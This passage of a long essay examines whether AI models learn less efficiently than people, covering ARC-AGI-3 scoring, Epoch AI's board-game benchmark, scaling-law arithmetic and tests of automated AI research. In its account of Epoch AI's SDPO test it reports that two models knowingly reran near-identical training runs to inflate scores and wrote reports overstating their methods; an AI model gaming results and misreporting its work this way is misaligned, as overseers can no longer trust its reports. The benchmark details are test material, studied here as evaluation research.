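Books, advice and earlier practice make the person look like a faster learner, while the exact input and the extra chips help the program. The difference in goals probably matters most, since AlphaZero's training wasn't designed to use few games.

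### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small, unfamiliar video games given to both people and machines. François Chollet, whose formula defines intelligence as efficient learning, co-founded the foundation with Mike Knoop.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the instructions tell AI models only that they are playing a game and should win. A player has to try actions, work out their effects, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

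The designers tried to rely only on knowledge that people have from infancy, such as that objects persist and collide, that things can be inside other things, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, keys or flowers, and green never means "go". This excludes many of the learned clues that help people in ordinary video games. People can still use their basic expectations about objects and space, which language models can presumably pick up from text and images.

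Each game also has to be new, so the designers checked whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. The designers also ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure that luck would not solve anything beyond the easy opening level.

Only 25 of the games are public. Official scores come from a "semi-private" set of 55, which companies' models are given during testing, and another 55 are for a competition. The designers had reason to limit access, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. When they tested it on an earlier ARC benchmark, it used the benchmark's own code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

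### How the score works

The unit of experience is an action, meaning a move that affects the game. If *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person needed for a level and *a* is the number the machine needed, the machine's score for that level is

score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)².

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. In a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5. A machine that did not finish the last level might get these results:

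| Level | Weight | Actions by the person | Actions by the machine | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.63. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 15, gives 44% for the game. Without the squaring, it would be 52%. The score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10 out of 15, so a player who leaves levels unfinished can't get a full score, however well they played the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

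In the first level, the machine was twice as fast as the person, but the formula caps this ratio at 1.15. According to the documentation, a level can earn at most 115%, but the formula squares the capped ratio, so the real limit is 132%.

The bonus matters when scores get close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a perfect score as matching or beating the median person's efficiency on every level, but the formula doesn't strictly require this. In a five-level game, a machine that earns the full bonus on the first four levels can take about 68% more actions than the median person on the last one and still score 100%.

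### The median of those who finished

The "typical successful person" in the formula has changed since the benchmark appeared. At first it was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize dropped this because one lucky early choice could set a standard that no amount of good reasoning would reach. The technical paper now uses the "upper-median best" human. Its example is the third-best of four or five people, which is the median of five and slightly worse than the median of four, although the term suggests someone better than average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the current baseline the median among players who completed the level. All three descriptions refer to roughly the same person.

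The baseline for each level counts only the people who completed it, so on later levels machines are compared with people who were good enough to get that far. This matters more than the use of a median. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In the 25 public games, people finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest, and the private games are harder than the public ones.

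Some of these people may have run out of time. About 480 members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, and the testers asked them to finish each game within about 20 minutes. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Participants received at least $115 for the session and $5 for each game they finished.

That payment rewarded finishing games, not using fewer actions. Pressing a key takes a person almost no effort, so it makes sense to try a few keys instead of thinking for a minute. People might use noticeably fewer actions if each one cost them money. The models' instructions didn't mention action efficiency either, but it's easier for models than for people to think for a long time before each move.

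### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 0.2% and xAI's Grok-4.20 got 0.1%. If every game had six levels, a system could score 0.5% by finishing only the first, easiest level at human speed in six of the 55 games.

Models sometimes scored much higher with help. In one variant of a public game, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself but 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. A harness is the software that surrounds a model, and this one let the model write code to look through its own past moves. In another game, the model still scored zero with the same harness. Firestone's distinction applies here, because the first zero came from the conditions of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation argues instead that when a harness works on some games and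 fails on others, the scores mostly reflect the cleverness of the people who built it.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself between moves. On the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's software condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

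| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | — |

The November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize, as quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The figure for Fable comes from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

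The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each key press would also do much worse. ARC Prize now reports both scores but still thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup.

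The amount of reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed made a big difference only on the standard setup, where Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. On the adapted setup, it ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave a score of 98.6% and the published version 99.99%. Different settings may explain this change too, since ARC Prize's results include 98.6% for the highest reasoning setting and 99.9% for the third highest.

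At the highest setting, with the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need to explore far more than people. Search programs do fit this expectation. The winner of a 2025 preview competition, which scored 12.58%, used a small neural network to learn which actions changed the screen and then tried those. Leading language models instead either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, mostly play with about as few actions as people.

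Astra's notes suggest that it did this by turning the picture into a compact code that recorded where objects were, how the controls affected them and which moves to make next. EMPA, the program that learned simple games by scoring possible descriptions of their rules, did something similar, but its designers had written the language of those descriptions, whereas Astra invented its code while playing.

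### Free thoughts and expensive games

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game. If a model considers and rejects a hundred moves before pressing one key, the test records a single action. AlphaZero would look much better under the same rule, since only the moves it played would count, not the 800 simulations it ran to choose each one.

This rule doesn't count people's thinking either, but people had limited time, while AI models were limited to five times the human median number of actions for the level. The action limit makes little difference to the scores, because a model that needed that many actions would score only 4% for the level anyway.

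The rule makes sense for measuring how much evidence a learner needs from the world, but it is misleading as a measure of the learner's total work. An extreme example is PRO-LONG, a different harness that let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, added rules for combat and the guards' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no such tools, not even a notepad, so these results reflect the model and its tools together.

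Money is one rough measure of how much thinking each game took. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. People cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. If they finished the private games as often as the public ones, each finished game would cost about $35 including the bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's price. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a person's brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, but this isn't a fair comparison with Astra's price, which also covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit.

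On the standard setup, Astra cost $49,791 with no extra reasoning and $26,098 with the most reasoning, presumably because a model that reasons less makes more moves.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra's result proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system's ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games cover a small part of this. They have fixed rules, clear goals and no random events, while real life is open-ended. ARC Prize made the same point when the benchmark appeared, before Astra's result.

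### Ten rounds of Earthborne Rangers

A model that solves a puzzle in a few minutes may still be unable to get better at something through practice. The research organisation Epoch AI tests whether models can improve this way using a long board game, Earthborne Rangers. According to its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The player explores a wilderness mostly by playing cards, so a model that is bad at interpreting pictures is not at much of a disadvantage.

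The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours. A player can reach up to 21 objectives, but has to discover what they are. Models get the rules, a card database and a map, and may keep notes. They play ten times and are told that only the last two games count, so they can use the first eight to experiment. The score is the better of the last two.

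In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not improve over 30 games. An expert human reached 20 of the 21 objectives, and the models stayed far below that. Newer models did better than those from a year earlier, but only because they played better from the start.

Epoch AI found two weaknesses in how the models played. The first was in handling fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty, so fatigue shortens the day and leaves the player fewer options. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got 7.7 rounds, while random play loses 3.5 and gets 5.3. These figures fit a simple formula: if a player starts the day with 24 cards and each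 round uses one card in addition to those lost to fatigue, the day lasts 24 / (1 + fatigue) rounds. The models could have almost doubled the length of their days by dealing with threats before pursuing objectives.

The models' other weakness was that they explored few strategies. Players choose a deck before each game, and the strongest decks can score about twice as much as the weakest. Epoch AI counted 32 broad types of deck. Many models used the same type for most of their practice games, and some never tried another. A person with eight practice games who knew that the choice of deck mattered would probably try several.

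Epoch AI then gave the models a guide of an experienced player's tactical and strategic advice. It helped them reach 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for something close to an answer key. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The first result resembles that of Llama 3.1, which read other players' messages about simple video games and still played badly, and better notes would not help a model that can't use good advice.

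### The 13 people in the baseline

The July report relied on one expert's memory for its human comparison, so between mid-July and mid-August Epoch AI paid 15 people to learn the game under conditions close to the models'. They used the same game engine through a website, had ten games, and received $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for reaching 10 and 15 objectives. Two dropped out, and the best of the remaining 13 reached all 21 objectives.

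These people came from the personal and professional networks of the researchers who built the test, and their experience with games varied. This makes them a very different baseline from the members of the public who tried ARC-AGI-3. Thirteen people are also too few to show exactly what an average learner would achieve, particularly since some had played this game before.

GPT-6 Astra then reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's reports. The card lets a player bypass much of the game, including fatigue. Other models had played it, but none had worked out how to make the most of it. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model can find one trick.

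The ban has a reasonable aim, but it makes the comparison with people less fair. Epoch AI collected the human scores before the ban, and the best human player had used the card, so newer models are compared with a record set using a card they can't play. Discovering a winning trick is also learning, and nobody would disqualify a chess player for finding an opening that beats everyone. Epoch AI reports that even with the card banned, the best models now score above the median person on average, and occasionally as high as the best person.

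### Does the test measure learning?

Epoch AI hired an independent organisation, Generality Labs, to audit the first version of the test. The auditors praised it as a game benchmark but were less convinced by it as a test of learning. A model's parameters don't change during the test, so it can learn only through its notes and through compaction, which replaces a conversation with a summary when it gets too long for the model to process. The auditors thought the setup made both harder than necessary, so the test might understate what models can learn. They found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategy.

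The auditors suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, using the same compaction method for all of them, and giving them many more games. Epoch AI declined, arguing that organising your own notes is part of the ability it wants to measure, and that people use each model with its developer's own software. It had also tried 18 games instead of ten, which cost much more and made little difference. The disagreement is again about performance and competence, because the auditors want to know what a model could learn under good conditions, whereas Epoch AI wants to know what it learns without much help.

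The settings affect scores a lot. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction happened earlier, a gain of nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower under the same change. In October, most leading models gained about two or three objectives from practice, so the choice of setting could hide a learning effect of that size or create the appearance of one.

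At the auditors' suggestion, Epoch AI now measures how much practice helps. It compares a model's score after the usual ten games with its score in a separate two-game run, where both games count. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten games than with two, in one version of the test. Other leading models gained two to three.

The newest result comes from Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, which reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The July finding was therefore right about the models of the time but did not hold for these models, released a few months later.

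Epoch AI calculates the gain differently for people, because they can't forget the game and start again. It subtracts the better of a person's first two scores from the better of their last two. Epoch AI acknowledges that this method may inflate human gains. Suppose a person's best score is 5 in the first two games and 13 in the last two, a gain of 8. If they had known that the first two games counted, they might have played more carefully and scored 7, for a gain of 6. A model that scores 7 in its two-game run and 13 in its ten-game run also gains 6, but it would seem to have learned less than the person. However, Epoch AI read the records of people's games and found that they had made an honest effort from the start, so the effect is probably small.

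Gains also have limits as a measure. A model that starts with 15 objectives can gain at most six, while a beginner who starts with two can gain 19. Two learners with the same gain may also be at very different levels.

### Sampling from all the games people play

ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers both reflect their designers' choices. Ying and colleagues instead want AI GameStore to sample from all the games that people might make for each other, and to give people and machines equal playing time.

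As a first step, researchers used language models, under human supervision, to make 100 games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. They tested seven leading models in short periods of play. On most of the games, even the best models got less than 10% of the average human score. The models struggled especially when they had to remember things, plan ahead or work out how the game's world behaves.

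These results are from early 2026, when the best models also scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so they are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. People also have an advantage because many have already played something like a popular phone game, so equal time with the new version does not give people and models equal practice. Top charts favour games that sell on phones and computers, so they are not a random sample of games. But the method can keep producing new games as models improve, which would make it harder for companies to prepare for the test.

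### What an unfamiliar game can measure

When a game is new to everyone, researchers can count each player's experience from the same starting point, which they can't do with chess. ARC-AGI-3 measures that experience in actions and EBR-bench in games. Both tests therefore measure marginal sample efficiency.

By that measure, premise 2 is false for the best current models on short, turn-based puzzles, where they need fewer actions than people. It was still true of this kind of puzzle in March. The change weakens the idea that a gap in sample efficiency reflects something permanent about machines. Comparisons based on AlphaZero's games can't show such a change, because they always use the same 2017 program.

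A test with detailed records can also show why a learner is slow. Epoch AI, for example, found that models wasted cards and tried too few decks. A chess rating could show that a model had stopped improving after a hundred games, but not whether it was failing to explore, misreading its notes or miscalculating.

The models have still had far more total experience than a person has. Companies could also have trained them on many puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. If it happened again, a model's efficiency on a new puzzle would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model would handle a completely different kind of task.

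In late November, more than two months after GPT-6 Astra's result, Patel still considered the ability to master unfamiliar video games quickly a key difference between people and AI. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence against that view for small puzzles that wait for the player to move. It is much weaker evidence about fast games with many characters and no clear goal, which are closer to what most people mean by a video game.

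Both tests are also much shorter than learning chess. Most people spend a few minutes on an ARC-AGI-3 game, and ten rounds of Earthborne Rangers take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours. The masters in Buenos Aires needed several hundred times as long as those ten rounds to reach that level. Nobody seems to have given people and machines the same unfamiliar game for even a thousand hours, so we don't know whether the best models would keep improving for that long, as people do.

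## What the gap in data shows about machine learning

If somebody ran that longer test on equal terms and machines still needed far more data than people, the result would show that people learn in some way that machines don't, but not what the difference is or how hard it would be to copy. Four writers have each interpreted the gap differently.

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a better learning method that nobody has found yet. In the discussion under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he lists several differences between brains and language models. Brains learn continually, plan with a model of the world, and never learn by pure imitation, unlike language models, which do this when they predict text. He adds that his guess about a single gaming graphics card rests mostly on estimates of how much computing the brain does, and only a little on the data gap.

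Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, concludes that general AI will take more than making current models bigger. He lists data efficiency as one of six problems that researchers would have to solve first, along with hierarchical planning, continual learning (learning after training), learning from video, generalization and reliability. He says that language models have made no progress on any of them, and that nobody can predict how long basic research will take.

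Byrnes could be right that a method is missing and Bouchard still wrong that general AI is far off. Somebody could find the method next month or in fifty years, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap. A commenter on the essay noted that companies could scale up a working prototype within about a year, as they did in 2025 with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Bouchard's claim of no progress is also out of date. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people in ARC-AGI-3, and the newest models had begun to improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers.

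The essay attributes most of the gap to priors, to the small size of AI models compared with the brain, and to known methods that companies have had little reason to use. It argues that the brain probably doesn't have a better rule for adjusting its connections. Researchers have built learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, but on ordinary AI hardware none of them matches the standard method for training large networks. This is decent evidence about the adjustment rule, but Byrnes's suggestion is about how the whole system learns and plans. The essay accepts his point that language models lack planning inside a learned world model. The main disagreement is over how much computing the remedies would need, which the essay estimates at no less than a thousand times what the best gaming card can supply.

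Patel argued in June that the gap is real and that larger versions of current models can't close it, and supported the second claim with a calculation.

### How much data a bigger model saves

Larger models need less data to reach the same quality, so the brain might learn from little data simply because it is so large. The essay puts the brain at about 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) and cites a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for one of the largest AI models. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is about 15 times as large as that model.

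Patel's reply in the essay for Dwarkesh Podcast uses a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, together with a model called Chinchilla:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes.

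The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Making the model 1% bigger and using 1% less data lowers the parameter term by about *a* per cent of its size and raises the data term by about *b* per cent of its size. At the best split, which researchers call compute-optimal, these changes cancel out:

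*a* × (parameter term) = *b* × (data term).

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28. If the data term is 0.1, the parameter term is therefore 0.1 × 0.28/0.34, or about 0.082. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can rise from 0.1 to 0.182 without making the loss any worse. Since the data term shrinks only as *D*^0.28, letting it grow 1.82-fold saves a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, in data. In general, the saving is

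(1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*).

The saving does not depend on *E*, *A*, *B* or the size of the original model. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the other two constants in 2024 and got 0.35 and 0.37, which makes the saving about 7. The table also includes two cases that Patel did not discuss.

| Change to the model | Data saved, 2022 constants | Data saved, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited parameters, starting from a compute-optimal model | 8.5-fold | 7-fold |
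| 15 times as many parameters, starting from a compute-optimal model | 4.2-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Unlimited parameters, starting from a model that had ten times the compute-optimal data for its size | 29-fold | 29-fold |

Patel's figure of about ten is therefore slightly too favorable to the machines. The low end of Patel's range for language models is 50,000 times a person's 200 million tokens, and unlimited parameters would still leave a gap of almost 6,000-fold. A model the size of a brain would leave a larger gap. Patel is right that size alone can't explain the gap in text.

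The last row matters more for driving than for text. Tesla's car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters according to the essay, which is less than a four-thousandth of the brain's synapses. Tesla trains this small network on an enormous amount of driving, so its split between network size and data is probably far from compute-optimal. If driving follows a similar formula, a bigger network could reduce the data needed by much more than Patel's factor of ten.

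The formula also describes models trained in the usual way. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) proposes instead to train networks with trillions of parameters on small, varied and carefully filtered data, adjusting the parameters in very large steps. Such a network would do badly for most of its training and then, if the idea works, settle on solutions that generalise as people's do. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be right, so it's a reason to test the formula in extreme cases rather than to reject it.

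### Methods that companies have little reason to use

The essay describes several ways to learn more from the same text. Repeating the data up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as using four times as much fresh text. Developers mostly prefer fresh text, since it has been plentiful and training on it takes about as much computing as repeating old text.

Another method finds pairs of similar documents in the training text. Researchers train a model to write one document of each pair from the other, then use it to produce new documents on the same themes. In an experiment with 3- and 6-billion-parameter models, adding these documents gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given.

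A third method trains a network on artificial sequences to build useful habits before training it on language. Researchers generated the sequences from simple patterns that spread across a grid, with a different random rule for each sequence, so the network could predict the next symbol only by working out the rule. After training on about 160 million tokens of these sequences, the network learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation. It also did better than a network prepared with ten times as much ordinary web text.

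These gains are real but too small to close the gap in text by themselves. Suppose, very generously, that the savings from the first two methods multiply with those from unlimited size, and that the second method gives the full 20-fold saving. Together they would cut the data needed by a factor of 8.5 × 4 × 20 = 680, which still leaves a gap of more than 70-fold out of the original 50,000-fold. The essay's interpretation therefore depends on priors and on what children see and hear to explain the rest.

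However, these ratios assume that people and models reach the same level of skill. The essay notes that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022. No person has reached a modern model's loss, however much they have read, so the 50,000-fold figure compares the amounts of text that people and models used to reach different levels of skill. On many other language tasks, people did better than those models after reading far less. We can't use a loss formula to work out how much data a machine needs to match people on those tasks.

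The formula also covers only models that learn to predict text from scratch, so it leaves out marginal sample efficiency, which depends on how much more data a trained model needs to learn a new skill.

### What one more skill costs

Patel believes that people have a large advantage here too. His evidence in the June essay is the industry that sells training data. Mercor and Surge, which recruit experts for this work, advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings or draft market research. Patel estimates that at least hundreds of experts work on each skill. During reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

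This shows that developers use a lot of data for each skill, but not how much they need. They can spread the cost over billions of uses, so, like AlphaZero's designers, they have little reason to stop early. They also want a model that prepares documents reliably for millions of customers, which is a higher standard than a new employee has to meet in the first week. Comparing a model with a person would require knowing how quickly the model's performance rises with the number of examples, and Patel doesn't give figures for that.

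In-context learning is the best counterexample to the idea that machines always need a hundred teachers to learn a new skill. The essay gives examples, such as learning a new programming tool from its documentation, but no measurements. ARC-AGI-3 measured something similar, and the best models needed fewer actions than people.

But what a model learns in context disappears when the session ends, unless the model keeps notes or is given the material again. A person who learns a programming language this month still knows most of it next month and can build on it. To make a skill permanent in a model, developers have to train it into the parameters, and Patel's hundreds of experts are needed for that training. The claim that machines need far more data than people for every added skill is false for many things a model can learn from its input. It may well be true for skills that take a person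 months of practice to master, but nobody has tested those on equal terms.

### Mathematics from inefficient learners

If the gap in data showed that machines lack general intelligence, we might expect them to fail at mathematical research, which requires a lot of it. In Patel's account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In autumn 2026, a model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the version of the proof written for Lean, a program that checks proofs, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

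In June, Patel doubted that models had become much better at learning from limited training data over the previous few years. If that's right, their mathematics went from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem with little change in sample efficiency, so poor sample efficiency can't have been holding it back.

One complication is that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, changed in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models on the same code from the company's own projects and reports that, since about February, the loss has fallen roughly seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. More data, more parameters or better methods could each produce such a fall, so it isn't clear that the models learned more from each token.

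A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, just as the rules of chess determine who has won, so a model can practise on as many problems as its developers can afford. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. AI's proofs are strong evidence that a learner can need a lot of data and still solve problems that no human expert had solved. They are weaker evidence about work in which nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

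### Why Patel changed the forecast

AI companies hope to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the data problem. The June essay ended with the open question of whether machines that learn so inefficiently could do that research. By November, Patel had decided that they could.

Mathematics was an important reason. Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics, because a developer mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a smarter model and doesn't need a theory of why. The person or machine trying to improve the recipe gets a score, just as a prover learns whether a proof is correct. Patel also cites signs that this is already happening. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of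 its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel's forecast therefore only requires models to be good at one field, AI research, in which they can improve how later models learn. They don't have to learn as efficiently as people. Patel thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything, but expects a year of automated research to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

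A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into scores that a machine can't cheat, and that this takes data. Patel replied that some good scores already exist, such as the loss on text a model hasn't seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. The reply about data draws partly on *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, in which Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Patel attributes the improvement in data mainly to better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers work on without being experts in any other field.

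Patel and Han's work supports the claim that AI could improve its own pretraining data. But they didn't study the later stage of training, for which companies hire lawyers and consultants.

### Better experiments from less computing

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments and learn from the results, which is one part of AI research. It measures experience in hours of computing on one advanced chip. A chip-hour is very different from a token of training text, but an experiment is also a way to get information, so a model that needs fewer chip-hours is learning more from each one.

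Twenty models and 24 human experts worked on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting a model for a new purpose. Each participant could use 40 hours of chip time and described experiments in words for the same AI coding agent to carry out, so programming skill did not affect the result. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model counted as twice as efficient.

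Averaged across tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. This comparison is demanding for the model because it sets the average of the model's runs against the best human attempt. On average, a run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

The tasks did suit machines in one way, because every participant could get a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from the models in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

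Jaffe and Sherburn then checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so this is hardly evidence that people are more inventive. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power for anyone to invent much.

The models' speed at reaching a good result has also improved faster than the quality of their final results. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, measured against the experts', have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

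### An invention that models could not match

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's more ambitious test. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked them to invent a new way to improve a language model after pretraining. The goal was to match the results of SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

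Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but only 15% at equal training time, because it made training much slower. Sol's method also seems to be copied from older ones. Both models reran almost identical training runs so that luck would make their methods look better, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the scores. Their reports made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were.

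Epoch AI didn't give human researchers the same task, so the test doesn't show that people would have done better. It also covered only one invention, a method that had already worked well enough to publish, and many research projects produce nothing comparable.

The follow-up tests are more relevant to how well models learn. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had already been exposed to SDPO, and Fable 5 got the paper's text in a separate run. None of them matched the original result. Astra came closest with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 stopped trying to rebuild the method after several failed experiments. These models only had to implement an existing method, not invent one.

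The two tests are compatible. Opus 5.5 did well when it could draw on a huge store of known techniques and get a score after each attempt. The models in Epoch AI's test had the same kind of knowledge but had to find something outside it and judge for themselves whether they had found it. For Patel's forecast to come true, models must either overcome this second kind of difficulty or make so much progress on the first that the second doesn't matter.

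### Where data could still slow things down

Even fully automated AI research might not close the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, responds to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all mental work by the end of 2027. People who expect a longer wait usually argue that a superhuman AI researcher would still need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible and points out that METR's evidence about the speed of AI research doesn't bear on it. A better learning algorithm would shorten the wait by needing less data, but some data, such as how patients respond to a new drug over five years, would still take five years to collect.

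Two researchers with opposing AI forecasts differ less than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, produces systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by next year. How long the AI has to play each game first will matter for the question of data.
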